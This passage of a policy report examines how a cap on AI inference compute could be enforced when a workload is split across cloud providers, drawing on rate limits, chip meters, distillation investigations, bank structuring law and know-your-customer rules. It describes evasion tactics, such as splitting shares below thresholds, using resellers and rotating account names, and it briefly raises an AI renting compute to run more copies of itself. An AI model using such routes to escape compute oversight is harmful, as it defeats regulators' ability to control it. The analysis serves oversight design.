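To check his readiness ratings, Ansari had a second person rate seven of the twenty mechanisms. They agreed exactly on five, and the second rater was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 when large disagreements were penalised more than small ones and 0.53, which is only moderate, in the simpler version. These figures are fragile with only seven items, and Ansari notes that changing a single rating would move the higher one by about 0.13. Nobody repeated his ratings against different adversaries, so the table above rests on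 one person's judgement.

### Rate limits

Rate limits are the existing control that most resembles an inference cap. Companies that sell hosted models automatically limit how many requests and tokens a customer can use each minute, to manage billing, abuse and scarce capacity. According to Ansari, Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute in May 2026, and its top standard tier allowed 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens.

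These limits are far below the proposed cap. Ten million tokens a minute is about 167,000 a second. At the earlier base case of 490 billion FLOP of chip capacity per token, reading them takes about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or about 80 H100s. About 1,200 organisations, each at the highest standard limit, would together reach the cap. An operator running near the cap would need a special contract, such as one for the reserved capacity that Amazon and Google sell, and would then deal with the seller's sales staff as well as its software.

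The limits apply to an organisation's account with one seller. OpenAI sets them for each organisation and model, and Amazon for each region and model. Anthropic counts requests against the same allowance whether the customer chooses US or global processing, so switching location does not raise the limit. But Anthropic does not count what the customer buys from OpenAI. Ansari describes rate limits as controls that each provider implements and enforces. He thinks an international agreement could harmonise them but not operate them directly.

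A government that wanted to turn these limits into a cap would therefore need a shared total that every seller checked or updated. To convert tokens into FLOP/s, sellers would have to reveal how much computation each model uses, which many treat as a trade secret. They would also need a common identifier for each customer.

### Measurements built into chips

Governments could also require chips to measure and restrict computation. This would help where the provider is untrustworthy, but it would not automatically solve the problem of splitting workloads.

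Chips already count operations and report how busy they are, but people outside the data centre cannot yet be sure those numbers are accurate. Rahman and Tajdari say that the customer or operator must not be able to alter the readings, the chip must sign them before sending them, and the monitoring software must be protected against replacement. Nvidia's H100 and some server processors already contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can prove what software it is running without revealing the data. Ansari expects hosted models to be able to offer such proofs within two or three years. He expects certificates for individual outputs, which would link each output to its input, its model and the protected hardware, to take five to ten years. These would be close to the compute record that Keep the Future Human proposes attaching to every output, but as Ansari defines them,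 they do not include the number of operations.

A signed meter would give a reliable total for each chip, but to give a total for each agent, it would also need to record which customer's agent the chip was running. Keep the Future Human proposes a remote governor for chips. A chip manufacturer in that role would receive measurements from its chips at every provider. But the manufacturer's customers are the cloud companies, and it would not know who was renting the chips unless those companies told it.

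Aguirre's allow-list of connections between chips appears to exist only as a proposal, although providers can already control connections inside their own data centres with switches and firewalls. If the list allowed fast links among 1,000 chips, no share of the split workload could run a single model copy on more than 1,000 chips. Stopping agents from exchanging text would require controlling every internet address they can reach, which would make them useless for much of their work.

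Location checks time a chip's reply to a server at a known location, and a faster reply locates the chip more precisely. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A circle of that radius around Frankfurt covers much of Europe. A reply within two milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres, which is often enough to identify the country, but not near a border. A fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, because the chip can't reply before the signal arrives. A slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away, since the chip may have delayed its reply or the network may have taken a roundabout route, as it did for one of Cunningham's providers.

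To verify where chips are, a regulator would need many reference servers and chips that can sign their replies. Ansari notes that the location records providers offer today show which region accepted and routed a request, but do not prove where the chips are. Reliable location checks would help a government establish which shares of a split workload run on its territory, but would not reveal that two shares belong to the same workload.

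### What each measurement costs in privacy

Some measurements would reveal more about honest customers than others. The table gives a judgement for each, assuming a regulator could collect that measurement from every provider.

| Measurement | Available now? | What it could show about a split agent | What it reveals about customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Yes | Maximum speed of each share | How much computing power they buy |
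| Chip readings | Yes, if the host controls the machine | That a share is running models, and when it is busy | The type and timing of their work |
| Connection records | Partly | Contact between two shares | Their business partners, suppliers and users |
| Token counts | Yes, for hosted models | Speed of a share, after conversion | How much they use each model |
| Text of requests | Often, for a limited time | Tasks and results passing between shares | Confidential documents and conversations |
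| Signed on-chip meter | No | A trustworthy total for each share | Little, if it reports only totals |
| Connection allow-list | No | Maximum size of a tightly linked share | Which machines work together |
| Location check | On some chips | Country hosting a share | Where their work runs |

Only connection records and the text of requests could directly link two shares of a split workload, and these are the most intrusive data to collect. A prompt containing the findings of an agent at another company would be strong evidence, particularly if investigators found the same text in that company's logs. But reading prompts at scale would expose the private business of many people who have nothing to do with a cap. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance and considers it unresolved whether privacy law in Europe and the United States would allow enough monitoring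 to enforce such rules.

A less intrusive scheme would collect billing records for every customer above the reporting threshold and examine connections or text only with a specific suspicion and a legal order. Few customers rent 1,000 H100s at once, so collecting the records would affect a small group, but it would miss workloads split into shares below the threshold.

The evidence might also be gone by the time anyone asked for it. Ansari reports that OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and lets some customers opt for no retention. Google keeps them for 90 days in its standard tier. The logs of an agent that ran for a week in January could be gone by March. Trusted execution environments would make the problem worse, since they are designed partly to stop the machine's owner from seeing the customer's data. A provider would still have its invoices and whatever it knew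 about the customer's identity.

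## How linked accounts have been caught in AI services and in banking

No inference cap is in force, so nobody has yet had to catch an agent split across cloud providers. But AI companies have caught customers who spread one operation over thousands of accounts, and American banks have long had to watch for depositors who break up large sums of cash. Investigators in both fields linked accounts by who was behind them, when they were active and what they did. They would have less evidence when enforcing an inference cap, because a company may have good reasons to use several cloud providers at once and providers do not record computation in a common unit.

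### Account networks that copied AI models

Distillation means training an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, which developers forbid competitors to do with their models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which produced more than 16 million exchanges of requests and answers. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, and it found that the companies had bought access from resellers, who spread the traffic over Anthropic's own service and the cloud platforms that host Claude.

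| Accused company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | What linked the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading of answers | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding and computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
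| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Request metadata, shared infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies confirmed that they had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The content of the requests helped too. Anthropic saw variations of prompts that look harmless on their own, such as one asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

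In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that it ran from 22 April to 5 June and produced more than 28.8 million exchanges. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reported almost 25,000 accounts. On average, each account made about 26 requests a day, which a busy human user could match, so a typical account's volume would not have revealed the campaign.

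The published dates give only rough limits on how long detection took. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. The letter about Alibaba is dated 10 June, so Anthropic found that campaign within seven weeks of its start. That is quick for an investigation of this size, but a regulator would have to find an agent split across providers within days or hours.

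The resellers kept the copying going by replacing banned accounts with new ones, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI's February memo to a House of Representatives committee suggests that its efforts to block distillation had not eliminated the problem either, according to Taipei Times (2026). The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes OpenAI's claim that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from.

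By October, Anthropic was reporting early evidence, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by 90% to 99%. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company concentrated on protecting the written record of Claude's reasoning, which is the most valuable material for training another model. It also banned or limited persistent abusers. Protecting the reasoning record would not help a regulator enforce a cap, because a split agent needs only the ordinary answers that every customer receives.

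The campaigns also used very little computing power compared with an inference cap. If each of Alibaba's exchanges involved 2,000 tokens, they would have used an average of about 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or seven H100s, at the earlier base case of 490 billion FLOP of chip capacity per token. A model that needed ten times as much computation per token would have used about 70. The Tribune reports that Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from these networks, but even three trillion tokens over three months would occupy only about 190 H100s. All of these estimates are well below Aguirre's reporting threshold of about 1,000 H100s, so a regulator who measured only computing speed would have missed every campaign.

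### What outsiders can check

Most of the evidence is in the AI companies' private records. Anyone can look up MiniMax's product plans or the profiles of Moonshot's staff, but only Anthropic has the request data it matched to them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping the copying, and it uses the episode to argue for stricter controls on chip exports. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, points out that OpenAI's account supports the same pattern. That agreement carries some weight because the two companies watched different platforms, although their interests are much the same.

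The strongest outside support comes from the US government. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names the three companies that Anthropic accused in February, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the six have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies may have relied partly on the US companies' own data, and some of their dates are imprecise. Their list of models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

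The agencies also say the Chinese companies deliberately spread their work over several providers and platforms so that no single one would detect it. They recommend that AI developers, cloud platforms and aggregators (services that sell access to many companies' models) compare what they see. The agencies' account is good evidence that organisations will go to the trouble of using many providers to avoid detection, but weaker evidence about how often they succeed, because the published cases include only campaigns that somebody found.

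Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee in April that the leading American AI companies have had "mixed success" in detecting and preventing misuse. She said they have to balance prevention against keeping their products easy to use. A company that asked every new customer for extensive proof of identity would probably lose some honest ones.

### Sharing signals between AI companies

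In February, Anthropic was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, citing unnamed sources, reported that by April the three companies were exchanging information on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

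Anthropic's June letter asked Congress to make this sharing easier. According to Music Business Worldwide, the company thinks antitrust rules, which limit cooperation between competitors, discourage AI developers from sharing information. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill that would help ensure that antitrust law does not deter legitimate cooperation on AI security.

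Antitrust officials are less convinced that the companies need new protection. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it could shield the largest firms from competition. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety. He cited a 2014 statement by the two agencies that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

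The 2014 statement's assurance covers sharing technical details such as the signature of an attack, but not competitively sensitive information about prices, output, customers or costs. This seriously limits its use for enforcing an inference cap. Two cloud companies could probably tell each other that an internet address belongs to a fraud network, but to add up the computing used by an agent split between them, they would have to reveal who their largest customers are and how much computing power each one buys. They could avoid exchanging that information if each reported separately to a public authority, as banks do with large cash transactions.

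### Cash reports and the offence of structuring

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The bank files a currency transaction report that names the person who brought or took the cash and anyone that person was acting for, normally with a taxpayer identification number.

The bank also has to add up smaller transactions. If it knows that several cash deposits made at any of its branches on one business day are by or for the same person, it must treat them as one deposit. It totals withdrawals separately. A customer who deposits $6,000 at one branch and $5,000 at another on the same day has made a reportable deposit of $11,000. If the customer takes the $5,000 to a different bank, neither bank has to report anything, and neither can normally see the other's accounts.

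Congress dealt with this gap by making the splitting itself a crime. 31 U.S.C. 5324 bars anyone from structuring transactions with one or more financial institutions to evade the reporting rules, even if the cash came from a lawful business. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement later the same year.

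Banks also catch some of these cases through suspicious activity reports. They must file one when they suspect that a customer is arranging transactions totalling $5,000 or more to evade the reporting rules. Typical signs are repeated deposits just under $10,000 and several people paying cash into one account on the same day. A bank normally has 30 days to file the report after it detects the activity, and it must not tell the customer about it.

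The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave banks and investigators ways to look for suspicious activity across institutions. Section 314(b) allows banks that register with FinCEN to share information about suspected money laundering and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. Under section 314(a), investigators can ask banks throughout the country, through FinCEN, whether they have accounts or recent transactions for a named suspect. Banks normally have two weeks to reply. A regulator could send cloud companies the same kind of request to find the remaining shares of an agent, but only after it had the name of a suspected operator.

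Even a bank that holds all the records may fail to connect them. TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering and reporting offences in October 2024. According to the US Justice Department, one criminal network moved more than $470 million through the bank, largely by depositing cash in other people's accounts, and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards so they would keep processing the deposits. A cloud company would also have a financial reason not to ask questions, since one share of the workload in the earlier example would bring in about $208,000 an hour.

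### How many cash reports anyone uses

FinCEN received about 20.8 million currency transaction reports and 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In December 2024, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies had accessed only about 5% of the currency transaction reports filed over the previous decade.

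The reports can be useful even if few of them are accessed. Investigators usually search the database for a person they already suspect, and an old report can then lead them to a bank account they didn't know about. The threat of a report may also discourage some criminals from using banks. But very few reports start an investigation by themselves, and the banks bear the cost of every report.

There are so many reports partly because the threshold has stayed at $10,000 since the early 1970s. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $73,000 in 2023. A fixed compute threshold would similarly catch more ordinary customers as chips improved.

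Officials could probably read every report filed at Aguirre's threshold of 1,000 H100s, because so few customers rent that many. A much lower cap would need a threshold of ten H100s, which would produce a database more like FinCEN's. Officials would look up customers they already suspected and leave most of the other reports unread.

### Identity, timing and behaviour under a cap

The clues that expose structured deposits and distillation networks would not all be available to someone looking for a split agent.

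| | Structured cash | Distillation networks | Split agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of record | Dollars | Requests and tokens | Chip-hours at some providers, tokens at others |
| Shared identity | Taxpayer number | Inferred from payments, addresses and metadata | No common identifier |
| Timing | Total for one business day | Traffic that rises and falls together | Speeds add up only while the shares overlap |
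| Suspicious behaviour | Repeated deposits just below the limit | Similar prompts in very large numbers | Possibly none |

Officials can add deposits at different banks directly because a dollar is worth the same at each. To add chip-hours to tokens, they must first convert both to FLOP, and neither kind of bill shows which agent the customer was running.

Investigators who know a depositor's taxpayer number can find the reports that several banks have filed on the same person. Cloud companies share no equivalent number, and whether customer-identity rules could supply one is a separate question. The distillation cases are encouraging because Anthropic traced accounts held under false names to individual researchers. It could do so partly because the networks had to manage thousands of accounts and reused payment methods and infrastructure. An operator with four large contracts would have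 far fewer chances to make such mistakes.

A day's cash total doesn't depend on when each deposit was made, but the parts of a split agent workload together exceed a rate limit only while they run at the same time. Daily or quarterly totals would not show this overlap, so providers would have to report when each workload started and stopped and how fast it ran.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the US agencies' warning signs for distillation include round-the-clock use without idle periods, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and coordinated activity across groups of accounts. Many lawful agents would also match that description, because they work at night, they start at full speed, and a company may run them in coordinated groups.

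Businesses also commonly use several providers to get lower prices, keep working when one provider fails, comply with rules on where their data is stored, or get enough chips when no single seller has them. In early 2026, when half the sellers that SemiAnalysis contacted were sold out, a large buyer might have had to use more than one. By comparison, a shop that takes in $30,000 in cash has much less legitimate reason to split it into four deposits of $7,500.

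A legislature could still borrow the idea behind the structuring offence and ban splitting a workload to evade a cap or its reporting rules. The ban would cover shares of the workload below the reporting threshold, and it would give employees and cloud companies a clear reason to come forward. Intent would be difficult to prove when the operator could claim it split the work because of price or capacity, so prosecutors would probably need internal messages or a witness.

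Resellers would make all of this harder. Anthropic found that one network mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, so an investigator who added up everything on the network would have overestimated what the distillers used. The Tribune reports that Anthropic also found queries to Moonshot's Kimi models being passed on to Claude. In those cases, the person who asked the question, the company that held the account and the company that ran the model were all different. An investigator would need the reseller's records to work out which customer's agent used a given amount of computation.

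### False alarms

As with hidden training jobs, even an accurate test for linked accounts would raise mostly false alarms if few customers were guilty. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic's safety system has a false positive rate of less than 0.1%. Suppose a company tests a million accounts, and the test flags 0.1% of innocent accounts and 90% of guilty ones. If 25,000 of the accounts belong to a distillation network, the test flags 22,500 guilty accounts and about 975 innocent ones, so 96% of the flagged accounts are guilty. If only 40 belong to a split agent, it flags 36 guilty accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 4% of the flagged accounts are guilty.

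Looking for links between customers makes false matches a bigger problem, because an investigator has to compare customers in pairs. For illustration, 0.1% of unrelated pairs might look connected by chance, though nobody has measured this rate for split agents.

| Customers compared | Pairs | False links | True links, if one agent has four shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | Fewer than 1 | 6 |
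| 1,000 | 499,500 | About 500 | 6 |
| 100,000 | About 5 billion | About 5 million | 6 |

The size of the shares decides which row applies. In the worked example, an operator at three times the cap has four shares of about 75,800 H100s each. Perhaps 20 customers worldwide rent that much from outside providers, so a regulator could question all of them without a statistical test. An operator who uses 301 shares to stay under the reporting threshold has to hide among many more customers, but those shares also form 45,150 true pairs. Even if the test found only a tenth of these pairs, the group would stand out among 1,000 customers, where chance would produce fewer than 500 false links, scattered at random. In practice, false links would probably cluster around resellers and common software, so the group would stand out less.

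The bottom row shows a much lower cap that thousands of companies could exceed. Four small shares among 100,000 customers would be nearly impossible to find this way. The regulator would need a tip or a name, much as investigators who search FinCEN's database usually do.

Enforcement of the structuring law has harmed people who were not the criminals Congress had in mind. In 2017 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), reviewed a sample of cases in which the IRS had seized money for suspected structuring. In about nine out of ten, it found no evidence that the money came from an illegal source. Many of the owners ran small businesses. They may well have broken the law, which applies even to legally earned cash. In 2019 Congress restricted such seizures to money from illegal sources or money structured to hide another crime.

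AI companies can penalise suspects secretly. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, and Help Net Security reports that providers can also switch suspects to weaker models without telling them. An innocent company treated this way might blame its own software for the bad results and never appeal. Under a cap, a regulator could ask the customer to explain its workload before anyone cut its computing power, although an operator evading the cap would keep running during the delay.

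## Know-your-customer and reporting rules, and what they would reveal

Anthropic had to infer from payment details, internet addresses and timing which accounts belonged to the same company. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would give a cloud provider much of that information at sign-up by requiring customers to prove who they are and who controls them. The United States has proposed or adopted several such rules for computing power since 2021. Each covers only foreign customers, only training or only certain chips, so no provider would have to report an American company that split a running agent among four cloud providers in the United States.

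### Identity checks above a compute threshold

Egan and Heim (2023) make the most detailed proposal in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They were mainly concerned with training and with Chinese companies that could rent the advanced chips that US export controls stopped them from buying.

Under their scheme, a provider would use its billing records to add up the computation each customer buys. It would raise a warning when the total reached 50% and then 80% of a threshold, and a customer that reached the threshold without passing an identity check would lose access. They suggest a starting threshold of about the computation used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. Based on banking practice, they think the check might cover:

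- the company's name, legal form, registered address, proof of incorporation and tax number;
- its directors, senior managers and board members;
- the names, aliases, birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of key staff and beneficial owners;
- the general purpose of the computing, and details of anyone to whom the customer sublets it.

The provider would keep these records and report to the government only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. Signs of risk include strong ties to a country of concern, an unclear source of money and a request for far more computing power than a leading model normally needs. An established American AI company would probably show neither of the first two signs, and whether it showed the third would depend on how officials defined normal needs.

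Egan and Heim exclude inference from their scheme, but a count of chip-hours does not distinguish it from training. If the threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a common outside estimate for GPT-4, each of the four large shares in the worked example of a 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s agent would set off the first warning after 37 hours and reach the threshold after 74. In practice the provider would know sooner, because orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team. Each of the 301 smaller shares, running just under 10^18 FLOP/s, would take about 231 days to reach the threshold. An operator who moved each share to a new customer name every six months would never have to pass the check.

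A threshold on total computation suits training, since a training run ends and produces a model, but it is a poor measure of how fast a customer computes. A customer running 100 H100s continuously would pass the same threshold after about six years without ever coming near an inference cap.

Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or far above it, so anyone just below it would stand out. This would help a regulator find the 301 shares if few honest customers rented about 1,000 H100s. But Egan and Heim were writing in 2023 about training, and many companies may now rent that many to serve their own products.

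An AI system might also try to rent computing power on its own, for example to run more copies of its software. Checking that every large customer is a real legal entity would make this harder.

### Who counts as the owner

Egan and Heim define a beneficial owner as American financial rules do, as anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it. They hoped that a rule requiring companies to disclose their owners to FinCEN from January 2024 would make shell companies less useful for hiding. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, so a cloud provider checking an American shell company could not count on a federal record of its owners.

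The 25% ownership test also works better for shell companies than for the organisations most likely to exceed a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. The rent in the worked example is $7.3 billion a year, and many companies that could pay it have no single owner with a quarter of the shares. If one of these companies rented through four subsidiaries, each might name a different manager as the person in control. A regulator would connect the subsidiaries more easily by asking for the ultimate parent company, and for individual owners only where there is no such parent.

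### Foreign customers and training runs

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for customers of infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS), or rented machines, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). The proposal drew on two executive orders. The first, from January 2021, dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers, carry out an attack and quickly move to new ones. The second, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, added a concern that foreign customers might train AI models that could help with such attacks.

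American IaaS providers would have to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small the account. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, they would collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. They would also have to identify foreign beneficial owners, using the same 25% test. If a provider could not form a reasonable belief about who a customer was, it would have to monitor the account more closely or close it.

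This would be more than providers collected at the time. Commenters told the department that there was no standard set of customer data, although providers normally required an email address and a payment method.

The proposal also covers foreign resellers, which buy capacity from an American provider and sell it on. The provider would have to require these resellers to verify their own foreign customers. This matters for a split agent because its operator may rent machines through a reseller and never deal directly with the company that owns them.

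The reporting duty is narrower than the identity check. A provider would report to the Commerce Department when it knew of a transaction that could let a foreign person train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have to at least identify the foreign person and state that the training run existed. Foreign resellers would send the same information to their American supplier, which would forward it to the department.

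An American operator running an agent would fall outside both duties. A foreign operator would have to identify itself to each of its four American providers, but none of them would report it, because the agent is not a training run. The four companies would have no reason to compare their records, and some might not have any, since the department could exempt a provider with a good enough programme for preventing abuse.

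The identity check probably wouldn't cover an operator that bought access to a hosted model either. The 2021 order defines IaaS as a service on which customers can run software they choose, but with a hosted model, the seller chooses the software.

The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, but the entry is based on a March 2025 copy of the document. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, so the duty to report training runs would need a new legal basis. The identity checks rest on the 2021 order, which Trump signed in his first term.

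### The cluster definition in Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 contained another reporting duty, and this one applied to Americans as well. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to tell the Commerce Department that it existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. Until the department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if it met three conditions:

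- its machines stood together in a single data centre;
- links of more than 100 Gbit/s connected them;
- it could in theory perform 10^20 integer or floating-point operations a second for training AI.

The last number equals Aguirre's proposed cap, but the order applied it to hardware in one place. Each share in the worked example runs at 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so a cluster just big enough for one share would not have triggered the duty. The word "integer" in the order makes this less certain, because each share would have reached 1.5 × 10^20 operations per second, above the threshold, if officials had counted operations on 8-bit integers.

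In September 2024 the department proposed a definition of a cluster that no longer required a single data centre but did require links of more than 300 Gbit/s. It would have covered a cluster spread over neighbouring buildings. It would not have treated the parts of a split agent workload as one cluster, since 30,000 agents that send each other every word they write need only about 50 Mbit/s.

The reporting duty also fell on whoever had the cluster, not its tenants. If one share of a split workload ran in a cloud company's 150,000-chip cluster, the company would have reported the cluster, but the government would have learned nothing about the tenant.

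### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 comes closer to what an inference cap would need. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an export licence for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau's reasons for the rule include the running of advanced AI models as well as their training. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing chip controls by renting computing power in third countries.

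A licence is required above a computing speed of 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, the threshold is 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 760 H100s, three-quarters of the level at which Aguirre would require operators to report a running model. A chip that works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones has the same TPP either way, so a statute that set an inference cap in TPP would avoid most of the dispute over numerical precision.

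The customer checks go beyond the name on the account. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule covers indirect access through an intermediary, and that suppliers are expected to keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on who owns or controls its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide the information, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises clients that a refusal creates a presumption that they know of a forbidden use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence is also required where someone uses the computing power to train or supply models for a restricted company.

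The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites joined by a physical or digital network so that they pool their machines, spread work between them and copy data as if they were one facility. It is unclear whether running one customer's agent in four data centres with different owners would make those sites linked. The customer would be dividing one workload between them, but the owners would not have networked their facilities. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up computing power among the main points on which companies should consider commenting.

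If a Chinese operator rented outside the United States, each of the four large shares would be about 100 times the threshold, so the data centres could not lawfully host them without a licence. Each of the 301 smaller shares would also exceed it, at about 16 million TPP. The operator would need 400 shares to bring each one down to the limit, all in data centres that did not count as linked.

The rule does not apply to a company whose headquarters and ultimate parent are in the United States, Europe or Japan. It also appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, because nobody exports or transfers those chips abroad. The 2024 proposal would have required the provider to identify that customer.

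Its legal footing is also uncertain. The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the bureau advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls. WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority.

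The rule now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. According to the National Law Review, monthly reports on these exempt shipments must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The government will therefore be able to see how much computing power an American cloud company has installed in Malaysia, but not how much each customer uses from hour to hour.

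### Rules for developers and chip makers

A US rule of January 2025 introduced a KYC form for factories that make and package advanced chips, according to Miller Chevalier (2026). The form helps officials find out who is ordering chips, years before anyone might rent them.

The EU AI Act requires model developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model reaches the training threshold of 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. Developers might mention a very large group of agents in those summaries, but the law does not require them to give a figure in FLOP/s.

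China has gone further on identity checks. Since 2017, its Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to obtain users' real identities before providing services such as internet access and online publishing, and the large Chinese cloud companies make customers verify their names. A British bill introduced in November 2025 would regulate large data centres, but its duties concern cybersecurity and incident reporting.

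Some sellers of hosted models check customers' identities even though no law requires it. In 2025 OpenAI began to require a government-issued identity document from organisations that wanted access to some of its most capable models, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. An operator who wanted to verify 301 accounts within 90 days would need 301 people willing to lend their documents, but the limit would barely affect one large customer with four ordinary contracts.

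### What each rule would reveal about the worked example

The table assumes that the operator rents four shares of 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s from four providers and runs finished models on them.

| Rule | American operator renting at home | Chinese operator | Who would hold the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's proposal | Identity and owners, separately at each provider | The same, and probably a high-risk report | Providers, and the Commerce Department for high-risk customers |
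| Proposed IaaS rule, 2024 | Nothing | Identity and foreign owners, if it rents from American providers | Providers |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | Size and location of any cluster above 10^20 operations a second | The same, for clusters the order covered | Commerce Department, without the tenant's name |
| Remote access rule, 2026 | Nothing | A licence application for each share outside the United States | Bureau of Industry and Security |
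| EU AI Act | Nothing about the running agent | Nothing about the running agent | European Commission, for training above 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre's proposed reporting duty | A quarterly estimate from the operator of the agent's total speed | The same, if its country had the rule | National regulator |

Only Aguirre's proposal would produce the number that a cap limits, and it depends on the operator reporting honestly. Under the others, a regulator would have either four correct customer files or none. Checking more customers' identities would help only if someone also collected their computing speeds and combined the files.

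None of these customer checks applies to an operator that owns its machines. Egan and Heim suggest that technology companies with very large computing resources could keep the same records about their own use, but they leave the details for later research.

### What a register across providers would need

Every provider could submit a short record on each large customer to a public register. The table shows what the register might contain for one hour if company X ran the worked example honestly and also had a training run in progress.

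| Provider | Account holder | Ultimate parent | Speed (FLOP/s) | Declared work | Declared links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Subsidiary 1 | X | 7.5 × 10^19 | Inference | Subsidiaries 2, 3 and 4 |
| B | Subsidiary 2 | X | 7.5 × 10^19 | Inference | Subsidiaries 1, 3 and 4 |
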